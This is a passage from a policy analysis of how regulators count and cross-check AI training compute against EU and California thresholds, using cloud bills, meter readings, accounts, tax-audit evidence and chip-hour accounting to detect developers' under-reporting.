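Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, includes in the cumulative compute total the activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including the main training run, fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and synthetic data generation. In its guidelines, the European Commission applies this broadly, so developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly changes the parameters. One model can therefore have two correct totals under the same guidelines, a narrow one for the 10^23 threshold and a wide one for testing whether it exceeds 10^25.

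Erben and colleagues, whose study represents their own opinion and not the Commission's, use a different criterion. They count computation that either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They include the latter because such inputs are of little use for training any other model, whereas an ordinary dataset can be used to train many.

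They would also let developers leave out operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model could then omit 19% of it and report 9.7 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

### Computation around the main run

The backward pass of training uses the intermediate results of the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete them and calculate them again. If they repeat the entire forward pass, training takes eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The invented run's total would then rise from 1.04 × 10^26 to 1.38 × 10^26 FLOP.

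The Commission does not count this recomputation. The test proposed by Erben and colleagues seems to include it, because the recalculated values depend on the model's current state and go straight into the next update. Yet they define utilisation as the tokens a cluster processes per second as a share of the most it could process, which excludes the repeated work. An engineer who counted the operations on the chips would find 53% utilisation where this measure gives 40%. A declaration therefore needs to define utilisation separately from training compute.

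In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object to leaving recomputation or abandoned versions of a model out of compute counts. They expect developers to exploit any rule that lets them omit large parts of their work.

Failed runs are the clearest example of abandoned work. The Commission excludes compute that contributes only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research. Erben and colleagues also count only the final run, leaving out discarded branches. If eight of the 60 days in the invented case went into a discarded branch, both methods would reduce the total to 9.0 × 10^25, but the cloud bills would still cover all 60 days.

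It is harder to decide what to count when a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the best. The developer could argue that the other four should not count because they provided only lessons. But when a developer generates 100 data samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts all 100, because the developer needed them to make the selection. The same reasoning applied to whole models would multiply the total by about five. The guidelines do not specify which approach applies.

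Synthetic data is the output of one model used to train another. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If a model with 10^12 parameters generates 10^13 tokens and the developer keeps one in ten, generating them all takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission counts all of it, including the compute used for the discarded tokens, unless the data is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would count none of it, because other developers could reuse the data and an auditor can seldom tell which model produced a text. They concede that recital 111 supports counting it.

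The Commission's exception for public data creates a loophole because a developer can publish its synthetic dataset and exclude the compute used to generate it from its total. The exception is practical because it may be impossible to distinguish public synthetic data from other public text, but that reason does not apply to the company that generated the data.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives scores for them and adjusts its parameters based on the scores. The parameter formula undercounts the compute if it covers only the adjustments. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to find each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

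Erben and colleagues count both parts, since the attempts depend on the model's current state. The Commission's general rule also covers both, but it excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the attempts. Erben and colleagues also exclude that training if the auxiliary model stays fixed, but include it when the two models improve each other during training. This matters more now that developers put more work into this stage. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, used about 20% of its compute after the main run.

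### When one model builds on another

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the invented model is the teacher and generates 10^12 tokens for a student, generating them takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP on top of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the student's own training.

The Commission excludes the teacher's training but includes the generation if the text is private, which puts the student's total at 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues also exclude the teacher's training. They don't count the generation if the student receives ordinary text, because that text is reusable, so the total is 9 × 10^24. They do count it if the student receives the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25.

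Casper and colleagues consider this the most serious loophole and would include the teacher's training, for a total of about 1.15 × 10^26. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which was partly distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its widely quoted $6 million budget does not include R1's training. Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude their training.

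Continuous training makes it unclear when one model ends and the next begins. The Commission treats the main training run as the start of a model and counts everything the developer does to it afterwards as part of the same model, even after release. A model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP that receives monthly updates of 6 × 10^23 FLOP would pass 10^25 in its fourth month, and the developer would have to give notice then. A developer might object that recital 111 mentions only work before deployment. Erben and colleagues would also count updates to the parameters, but they leave open when an updated model becomes a new one that requires its own notification.

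The European Commission generally treats a company that extends another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original amount and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. The company has to document only its modification.

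Under the one-third test, a modified model can exceed the threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose again that the original model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A second company that adds 3 × 10^24 exceeds one-third of that and becomes the provider of a model with 1.1 × 10^25, which requires notice. If it adds 2.5 × 10^24, the modified model is still above the threshold at 1.05 × 10^25, but the company stays below one-third and does not count as a provider under this test. The original developer does not owe a notice either, because it did not do the extra work. The Commission could decide such a case differently, since the one-third test is only an indication.

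Erben and colleagues set no such share. For a model assembled from existing ones, they count the compute of the largest component instead of the sum. A mixture-of-experts model assembled from ten models of 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore counts as 5 × 10^24 FLOP, before any further training. The Commission adds the components and gets 5 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recognise that their rule would let developers hide compute in many components of similar size, and would reconsider it if that happened.

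### Seven principles for a common count

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles to make such gaming harder and to help companies and jurisdictions count consistently:

1. Count all the cost and compute that the developer spent on the way to the final system.
2. Exclude what others spent on existing resources that are openly available.
3. Exclude activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society.
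4. Accept reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemised reports that others can audit.
6. Set independent thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update thresholds and standards regularly.

Two authorities could adopt all seven principles and still reach different numbers. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and uses it for three students, one of which takes another 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train. One authority attributes all of the teacher's compute to each student and gets 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP for this one. The other divides the teacher's compute equally among the three and gets 9 × 10^25. Both count the compute upstream of the student, but the principles contain no rule for dividing it among several models. The same problem arises with general research that benefits every later model, and Casper and colleagues accept that such grey areas will remain.

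Excluding open resources is simple in most cases, but it gives a different total from the Commission's method when a company extends an openly released model. In the example above, the company would count its own 3 × 10^24 FLOP but not the 8 × 10^24 it inherited. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may still want to count anything the developer itself released recently, for instance in the six months before development began. This would close the loophole for published synthetic data, but two authorities that chose different periods would again disagree on the total.

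The exclusion for safety work requires the most judgement. Casper and colleagues give training a model to refuse criminal requests as one example, and would require developers to justify each exclusion with evidence. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques at all, because these techniques often improve capabilities too.

A separate cost threshold does not make the compute figures agree, but it catches developers that reduce computation by spending more money. For example, a developer could replace machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of computation, with data written by people, which is expensive but takes almost none. Regular updates could create new discrepancies if authorities make them on different dates. The seven principles narrow the choices but do not settle them, and Casper and colleagues leave concrete standards to later work. Their call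 for itemised reports is the most useful of the seven for authorities that cannot agree on a definition.

### Reporting the inputs

A total can be used only for the purpose for which the developer calculated it, but if the developer also reports the parts, each authority can apply its own rule for what to count. The table shows a second invented model, near the EU threshold. Its last three columns show what each approach would count, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

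| Activity | Compute used | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, attempts and updates | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Private synthetic text from a teacher | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Training the teacher | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Discarded branch | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning only for safety | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
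| Total | 16.5 | 11.3 | 9.1 | 16.4 |

The model exceeds 10^25 FLOP by the Commission's count and by Casper and colleagues' count, but not by Erben and colleagues'. An authority that received only the Commission's total, rounded to 1.1 × 10^25, could not work out the other two totals, but one with the itemised list could do so by adding up the relevant items.

To correct a utilisation figure, an authority needs the number of chips of each type, the hours, the number format and the definition of utilisation. To check a parameter estimate, it needs the active parameters and the tokens processed, including repeats. To add recomputation, it needs to know how much of the forward pass the developer repeated. Erben and colleagues ask developers to keep records of most of this: the chips allocated to each stage, measured utilisation, duration, the model's structure and the assumptions behind the estimate.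 Casper and colleagues would add the purpose of each activity and the reason for every exclusion. The Commission's notice requires only the total and a description of the method.

Itemising can require parameter counts and dataset sizes, which developers regard as more sensitive than hardware figures. Hardware records also cannot separate two activities that share a chip, so a developer would have to reserve chips for each activity or calculate the split from the model's structure.

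Developers can also declare false inputs, but these are easier to test than a false total. A developer trying to bring the second model below 10^25 by the Commission's count could declare a total of 9.1 × 10^24 and later claim to have used another definition. On an itemised form, it would have to leave out the synthetic text or misstate the number of tokens, and the provider that rented out the chips used to generate that text would have a bill for the rental.

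## Checking a declaration against other parties' records

A cross-check compares a declaration with a record that a different party or method produced. For example, a cloud provider's bill can reveal an omission in a developer's declaration because the developer did not write the bill. A cross-check works only if the second record does not share the declaration's errors and the party that keeps it does not share the developer's interests.

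Many pairs of records fail this condition. Suppose a developer underestimates its utilisation, and the checker uses the same figure to convert a cloud bill into FLOP. Both totals contain the same error, so they agree. Hardware and parameter estimates come from different methods, and comparing them can expose an error in either, but the developer supplies both and can choose inputs that match. An energy figure from the developer may just be its own chip-hours multiplied by a power rating.

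Bills are more reliable because the provider and the customer have opposed interests. The provider wants payment for every hour it supplies, and the customer does not want to pay for hours it never received. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud providers could support AI regulation, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) consider it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter billing data to avoid monitoring. This applies to a customer acting alone, but a provider that has invested in its customer might be willing to help alter the data.

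### Cloud bills and cluster data

For the invented run in A, B and C, the bills show 72 million chip-hours, which could have produced at most 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At the 20–60% utilisation typical of language-model training, those hours would have produced between 5.2 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

An upper limit can confirm that a developer stayed below a threshold. For example, the limit for B is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so nobody could have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP on those chips alone. But an upper limit can't reveal under-reporting, because the bill is consistent with any declared figure below the limit. To challenge a low figure, the checker needs a lower limit, which requires evidence of how heavily the chips were used and whether they were training the model in question.

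Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often collect data on cluster activity to improve their services. Counters on a chip record how many instructions it has executed, and other tools measure how fast data moves through its memory. A checker can use these readings to replace an assumed utilisation with a measured one. Providers cannot take these measurements for every customer. Some customers rent "bare metal", machines on which they run all the software themselves, so the provider may control only the network.

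Even a perfect count of operations gives only an upper limit on any one model's compute, since some of the operations may have served another purpose. The count can also exceed a correct declaration if the developer repeats the forward pass to save memory, because the European Commission does not count the repetition.

Network traffic helps show what the chips were doing. A developer might claim that it used 20,000 chips to train ten small models instead of one large one. That claim is hard to believe if all 20,000 chips exchanged data throughout, in the pattern typical of a single run. Large training runs also keep their chips busy at a fairly constant rate and send little data to the outside internet.

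Software can recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, on which classifiers identified AI workloads from ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy. They caution that research in this field has mostly used jobs the researchers ran themselves on a few hardware set-ups, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator. A customer could disguise a run, for instance with deliberately inefficient code, though the wasted computing time would be expensive on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

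The legal obstacles are greater than the technical ones. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and they suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it as proof. Developers with something to hide would stay out of such a scheme, but their absence would suggest they were hiding something only if nearly all other developers took part.

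### Electricity

A utility has no stake in whether a model crosses a threshold, so its meter readings are more independent than a cloud provider's bills, but they are harder to convert into operations. The checker first calculates chip-hours by dividing the metered electricity by the power each chip needs, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and then applies a utilisation figure as before.

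Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts for roughly 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the invented run's 72 million chip-hours would use 101 million kilowatt-hours. A checker who knew only this electricity total, and assumed between 1.0 and 1.8 kilowatts per chip, would calculate between 56 million and 101 million chip-hours.

Electricity use is also a poor guide to utilisation. A busy chip draws considerably more power than an idle one, but Heim and colleagues point out that power does not rise in proportion to performance. Chips also use energy to move data. Tests on the same type of machine can improve estimates of utilisation from power use.

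The AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Erben and colleagues propose that the authority derive chip-hours from energy data and compare them with the developer's estimates, provided the data are detailed enough. EU rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for a few hundred AI chips, to report their energy performance, but yearly figures for a whole site usually lack the necessary detail. If the site in A ran at the same load all year, the 60-day run would account for only a sixth of its annual consumption.

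### Company accounts

Accounts are useful because a developer often has reasons to record its compute spending in full. Costs reduce its taxable profit, and investors expect an auditor to check them against invoices. A developer that understated its compute to an AI regulator would have to make its accounts match the understated figure or risk a contradiction.

However, the price of an operation is uncertain. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, which would put the invented run at $73 million. They also report that operations become cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so the same money would buy 1.8 times as many two years later. No standard specifies whether a training cost should include salaries and failed experiments.

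A single run may be too small to notice in a large company's accounts. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and a $73 million run is less than 1% of that. A developer that buys its chips also spreads their cost over several years, regardless of how much it uses them each year. Accounts are more useful for identifying which suppliers the developer paid, so that the checker can ask them for records of chip-hours.

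### Performance

A language model's error on unseen text falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow, and this error can be used to predict scores on standard tests (benchmarks). Erben and colleagues suggest working backwards from benchmark scores to estimate training compute, for example in spot checks of models that developers have declared to be well below a threshold. The authority can run the tests itself without needing anyone's records.

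The check should not rely on the scores that developers publish. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 publications from 12 model developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from the accompanying information. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests and lack of access to the conditions under which the developer ran the tests.

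When compute is estimated from a model's test score, small errors in the score become large errors in the estimate, because each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, a 3-point error, which rewording the questions might cause, changes the estimate by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2. A developer whose methods are three times as efficient as those behind the comparison models will appear to have used three times as much compute as it did. A developer can also train a model to do badly on the tests, which lowers the estimate.

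The table applies the four kinds of record to the invented run, whose true total is 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. The ranges for power, price and performance are illustrative assumptions.

| Record | What the checker knows | What the checker assumes | Estimate in FLOP | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | 72 million chip-hours | Utilisation of 20–60% | 5.2 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 3 |
| Electricity | 101 million kilowatt-hours | Utilisation of 20–60%; 1.0–1.8 kilowatts per chip | 4.0 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26 | 5.4 |
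| Accounts | $73 million, if the accounts show the run separately | Price per operation correct to within a factor of 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26 | 4 |
| Performance | Benchmark scores | Scores correct to within 3 points; efficiency within a factor of 3 of comparable models | 1.7 × 10^25 to 6.2 × 10^26 | 36 |

All four estimates put the run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but none can establish whether it exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

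### How large a gap must be to matter

Honest estimates differ, so the checker has to decide how large a gap deserves attention. These errors multiply, so logarithms are easiest to work with. Suppose a declaration and a record each have a typical error factor of 1.5, meaning that about two-thirds of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.5 of the true value. The standard deviation of each estimate's logarithm is then ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

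If the two errors are independent, the difference between the logarithms has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 0.573. Two standard deviations are 1.147, so a gap stands out from ordinary error only if one figure is more than about e^1.147 ≈ 3.1 times the other. Honestly reported figures would differ by more than this about 5% of the time, and half of those differences would be in the direction that suggests under-reporting.

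More records help less than one might expect. If the checker compares the declaration with the geometric mean of n independent records, the gap that stands out is

1.5^(2√(1 + 1/n)).

This is 3.1 for one record and about 2.5 for four. An unlimited number of records would lower it only to 2.25, because the error in the declaration itself remains.

These gains require the records' errors to be independent. Bills and meter readings both need a utilisation figure, and a typical price per operation already assumes one. If utilisation causes half the variance in each of four records, the smallest detectable gap is 2.8. If it causes all the variance, averaging four records is no better than using one, and the gap is 3.1 again.

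An error shared by the declaration and the records is worse than an error in only one of them, because comparing the two won't reveal it. If the checker uses the developer's utilisation figure of 30% when the true figure was 40%, the two totals will agree and both will be a quarter too low.

Comparing inputs such as chip-hours is often better than comparing totals in FLOP, because both the developer and the cloud provider can count chip-hours with little error. If each count has a typical error factor of 1.05, a gap of about 15% stands out. A developer that omitted jurisdiction C from its declaration would report 50 million chip-hours instead of 72 million, and comparing this with the three bills would expose the omission. Comparing FLOP totals might not, because a gap of only a factor of 1.4 could fall within their margin of error. Utilisation and the purpose of the work would still need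 separate evidence.

### The tenfold test

Erben and colleagues propose a much wider margin. Each developer would submit a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate, and a gap of more than tenfold would count as evidence of non-compliance. They also report that honest estimates by the two methods differ by at most a factor of about two, but they do not say what an authority should conclude from a fourfold or sevenfold gap.

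If errors are independent and of the size assumed above, a tenfold discrepancy is four standard deviations. A threshold set there would almost never flag an honest developer by chance, but it would also miss most dishonest ones. The table shows how often a check would flag a declaration as too low.

| Declared figure | One independent record, flagged above 3.1 | Average of four independent records, flagged above 2.5 | One independent record, flagged above 10 |
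|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 2% | Below 0.01% |
| Half the true value | 21% | 32% | Below 1% |
| One-third of the true value | 47% | 66% | 2% |
| One-fifth of the true value | 79% | 94% | 11% |
| One-tenth of the true value | 98% | Over 99% | 50% |

A developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP could declare 9.5 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, and would probably pass the tenfold test.

The table makes the test look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the second estimate comes from someone other than the developer. In the proposal, the developer supplies both estimates and can reduce them together. Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting. They think direct verification would require giving the authority or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

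A tenfold gap can also be an honest mistake, so it does not show that the developer intended to mislead anyone. For example, if a developer forgets to count repeated passes over its data, its parameter estimate can be far more than ten times too small.

The authority could instead scale its response to the size of the gap. If a developer's own two estimates differ by more than a factor of two, the authority can ask for the inputs. A difference of more than a factor of 3.1 between the declaration and an outside record would justify a formal request for documents. Some of these requests would go to honest developers, probably fewer than one among the 25 models at the low end of Erben and colleagues' projection and about 46 among the 2,007 at the high end.

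### A developer that owns its data centres

A developer with its own data centres has no cloud bill, or only an internal one, as at Google. Heim and colleagues think the incentive to collude on false reporting is unusually strong in these cases, and also when the developer and cloud provider are close partners, since both gain from rapid AI progress.

The nearest outside records are then the chip seller's invoices and the utility's meter readings. If the invented developer had bought its 50,000 chips, the invoices would put the same upper limit on the 60-day run as the rental bills did, 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. But the developer would still have the chips after the run, and over a year the limit would rise to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, too high to be of much use for checking one model. A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, may not have a seller's invoice either, so a checker would need the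 manufacturer's delivery records.

Hourly meter readings can help distinguish training from inference, because training tends to draw steady power while customer demand for inference varies through the day. But at Project Rainier, Anthropic switches some chips to training when customer demand falls. The site's total consumption would then stay fairly steady, and a checker might mistake a mixture of training and inference for one long training run.

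Some of the developer's employees can identify the model that used the compute, which no invoice or meter reading shows. Erben and colleagues discuss whistleblower protection for the staff of developers and cloud providers as one option. They note that the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and leave open whether anything more is needed. For data centres that developers run themselves, Heim and colleagues also consider direct inspections and rules like those for companies that own banks.

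### A customer with several cloud providers

When a developer splits a training run among cloud providers, each bill can be correct and still show little about the total. Heim and colleagues compare deliberate splitting to "structuring" in finance, where customers break up a payment to avoid a reporting limit. They expect a well-chosen threshold to make splitting difficult. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold is just above the current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it, and few companies can supply enough chips.

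The argument depends on how far the run exceeds the threshold. The hypothetical run would need at least eleven providers to keep each share below 10^25 FLOP, but only two to keep each share below 10^26 FLOP. Using several providers is also not suspicious in itself. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, names eight suppliers.

A developer can also split a run over time by training for some weeks with one provider and then moving the unfinished model to another. To detect this, Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the rate of computation as well as the total. At 40% utilisation, the chips in A perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They would perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which Erben and colleagues regard as the likely maximum length of a training run. The clusters in B and C would also exceed 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a rule based on annual rates would flag all three, along with anyone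 else who rented about 8,000 such chips for any purpose.

Network data can link the sites. If the chips in A, B and C train one model at the same time, the sites must exchange results during the run. Cloud providers meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, so transfers that match in size and time are evidence of joint work. But someone has to see the data of all three companies to find these matches, which raises problems of commercial secrecy and competition law.

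The checker must also know about all three providers. If the developer omits C and declares only the 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP performed at A and B, the bills from A and B will match the declaration. The developer's accounts should show payments to C, unless another company in its group made them. If the accounts don't show these payments, the checker has to search for undeclared chips directly.

### Evidence from taxation

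Tax authorities have compared declarations with third-party records for far longer than AI regulators have. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

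The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties, such as employers, had reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Because the authority chose whom to audit at random, the result is representative of Danish taxpayers. The authority did not assign types of income at random, so other differences between wages and income such as business profits may explain part of the contrast. Audits can also miss income that left no record.

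The results in Ecuador were much less encouraging. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied almost 8,000 notices that the tax authority emailed to firms in 2011 and 2012. Each firm had reported less revenue than the authority calculated from other sources, including its customers' purchase reports, credit card sales and customs data. Between 11% and 19% of the firms amended their returns, depending on the year.

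Some notices stated the amount the authority had calculated. Firms that responded to these by raising their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy, and more than a third of the amending firms matched the authority's figure exactly. When the notice gave no amount, firms added only 36 cents per dollar.

The firms also increased their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. Their taxable profit therefore rose by only (1 − 0.96) × 0.93 dollars, or 3.7 cents, per dollar of discrepancy. They most often changed the line "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. Some of the added costs may have been real, but the authority could not tell without a full audit, because third parties reported only part of each firm's costs.

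Carrillo and colleagues compared each firm's returns before and after the notice, without an explicit control group. The comparison is still fairly convincing because firms that received no notice hardly ever amended their old returns. The returns covered years that had already ended, so firms could change what they reported but not what they had earned. The 96-cent figure applies only to firms that chose to raise their reported revenue, and the study gives no such figure for the majority that ignored the notice.

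An AI developer could respond in the same way. Suppose it declares 48 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the authority replies that the cloud bills show 72 million. The developer can accept the higher number and keep the total the same by lowering its utilisation to 27%, which is within the normal range. Or it can attribute the additional 24 million hours to exploratory research, which the European Commission does not count. Another party has a record of the chip-hours, as with revenue in Ecuador, but utilisation and purpose are like administrative costs in having no such record unless the cloud provider has measured them. An authority that corrects the hours therefore needs to have the developer commit to its utilisation and purpose figures before the developer sees the bills.

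The difference between Ecuador's two kinds of notice is another reason for the authority to withhold the provider's figure at first. A developer that knows the figure can match it, which doesn't show whether the rest of its declaration is accurate. If the developer corrects its chip-hours without knowing the figure, the authority can compare the two to see how complete the correction is.

The rates of evasion and response in Denmark and Ecuador do not carry over to AI developers. Denmark's results come from thousands of taxpayers, while a regulator of the largest AI developers may deal with a few dozen companies. That is too few to estimate a reliable rate, though the regulator could examine each company individually. Ecuador's tax authority relied on emails, about 7% of which bounced in two of the three rounds. Under Ecuadorian law, it could prosecute a firm for failing to amend only if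 it had delivered the notice in person. The Commission knows the large developers and can fine them, so it should get more replies, but developers could still respond by moving the discrepancy to another line of the declaration.

Collusion is a greater concern with a cloud provider's records than with an ordinary employer's wage report, because the provider may have invested billions in its AI customer and may depend on it for a large share of its sales. The provider's records are also harder to compare with the declaration. An employer reports the same wages that the employee must declare, but a cloud provider's bill shows chip-hours, and the customer must declare training compute.

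The incentives also differ, because a taxpayer can gain from every dollar of income left out, whereas a developer avoids duties under a compute threshold only if its declared total falls below that threshold. A developer that used 10^27 FLOP would have to hide 99% of its compute to escape the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. One that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would need to hide only a third, and the true total would then exceed the declared one by a factor of 1.5, which is too small a difference for a comparison of totals to detect.

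## Checking that no computing power has been left out

Cross-checks can confirm every training run a developer has declared and still miss an undeclared one. To find one, an authority needs a total for computing power that does not depend on the developer's list. It can start with all the chips the developer could have used and check what they were used for.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the search for undeclared work into two checks, one covering chips that the authority knows about and the other looking for chips that it doesn't. A developer hiding a run will use whichever chips are less likely to expose it, so thorough checks of known data centres achieve little if nobody looks for unknown ones. A developer could also split the work between known and unknown chips to keep both parts too small to notice, so Baker and colleagues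 suggest setting the limit for each check at half the amount of computing that matters.

Counting AI chips intrudes much less on unrelated activities than accounting for electricity, datasets or algorithms would, because the chips have few other uses and thousands of them take up a lot of space. Electricity has many other uses, and datasets and algorithms take up hardly any room.

### Compute accounting

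Compute accounting compares what a set of chips could have done with what the developer can show that they did:

unaccounted compute = capacity − verified uses − verified idle time.

A data centre's capacity in chip-hours is its number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a check in which the data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and lets a verifier confirm the entries. The data centre then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. The paper concerns agreements between rival states. A company that reports to a regulator is probably an easier case, since it has fewer means of deception than a government.

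The invented developer has 50,000 chips in three jurisdictions, so its capacity over a 90-day quarter is 50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million chip-hours. The 60-day training run took 72 million of them. The table shows one way the rest could be divided, in millions of chip-hours.

| | A | B | C | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 43.2 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 108 |
| Training | 28.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 72 |
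| Serving customers | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 28 |
| Verified idle time | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Unaccounted for | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Unaccounted share | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |

A gap of 3.7% looks small, but 4 million chip-hours are what about 1,850 chips supply in a whole quarter. At 40% utilisation, they could hold

4,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is more than half the EU threshold. In a fleet of one million such chips, the same 3.7% would be 80 million chip-hours, or about 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than the entire declared training run, and it exceeds California's threshold as well as the EU's.

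A percentage tolerance therefore lets the largest developers hide the most. The tolerance needs an absolute limit in FLOP, which the authority can convert into a percentage for each fleet. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. This is 6.4% of the hypothetical developer's quarterly capacity, but only 0.32% of the quarterly capacity of a million chips. To rule out a hidden run of that size, a developer with a million chips would have to account for 99.7% of its chip-hours in the quarter.

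The limit also has to apply to the whole fleet. If the authorities in A, B and C each tolerated a gap of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, all three would approve the accounts in the table, because the largest gap in any one jurisdiction is 2.3 × 10^24. The authority should also add up the gaps over at least a year, because a single training run may last that long and a developer can pause a run and resume it later. Four quarters like this one would leave 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained.

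### Verifying the uses and the idle time

The 72 million chip-hours for training are only as reliable as the utilisation figure behind them. In one of the methods that Baker and colleagues propose, the verifier first confirms how many operations the declared run required, for instance by repeating parts of it. It then works out how many chip-hours the run should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

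At 40% utilisation, the declared 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP would take all 72 million chip-hours. But if the developer has found a way to reach 50%, the run takes only 57.6 million, and the developer can use the other 14.4 million for an undeclared run of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP without leaving a gap in the account.

The verifier can prevent this by assuming 50% utilisation from the start, but that penalises an honest developer that reaches only 40%. Such a developer could account for only 57.6 million chip-hours of training, and its unaccounted share would rise from 3.7% to 17%. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation that developers achieve in practice and giving less efficient developers technical help to reach it. Their other two methods use devices that measure chip activity.

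The computing power used to serve customers is harder to verify than the computing power used for training. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, so the number of answers a model produced is a poor guide to the chip-hours it needed. If the developer overstated the chip-hours used to serve customers by a tenth, it could hide 2.8 million chip-hours of other work, enough for 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

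Idle time needs evidence too, such as meter readings for the servers or maintenance records for broken machines. Without it, the developer could report an undeclared run as idle time, much as firms in Ecuador offset their corrected revenue by reporting administrative costs that nobody could check.

Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of verification difficult overall. To repeat parts of a run, the verifier needs a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

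### When several registers describe the same chips

The capacity figure can also be wrong, especially if an authority assembles it from the registers of landlords, cloud providers and developers. Suppose the landlord in C and the cloud provider that occupies the building both report the building's 15,000 chips. If the authority counts them twice, its total rises to 65,000 chips, unaccounted compute rises from 4 million chip-hours to 36.4 million, and the developer faces an investigation over chips that do not exist.

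Counting a use twice has the opposite effect. If the developer and a cloud provider both report the same 3 million chip-hours and the authority adds them together, the gap shrinks from 4 million to 1 million. This error is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to investigate a small gap.

Chips that move between jurisdictions can be counted twice or not at all, depending on the reporting dates. For example, 5,000 chips might leave jurisdiction A on 20 March and arrive in jurisdiction B on 10 April. If both jurisdictions count on 31 March, neither includes them, and the accounts omit 2.5 million chip-hours for the three weeks in transit. If A counts on 15 March and B on 15 April, both include them.

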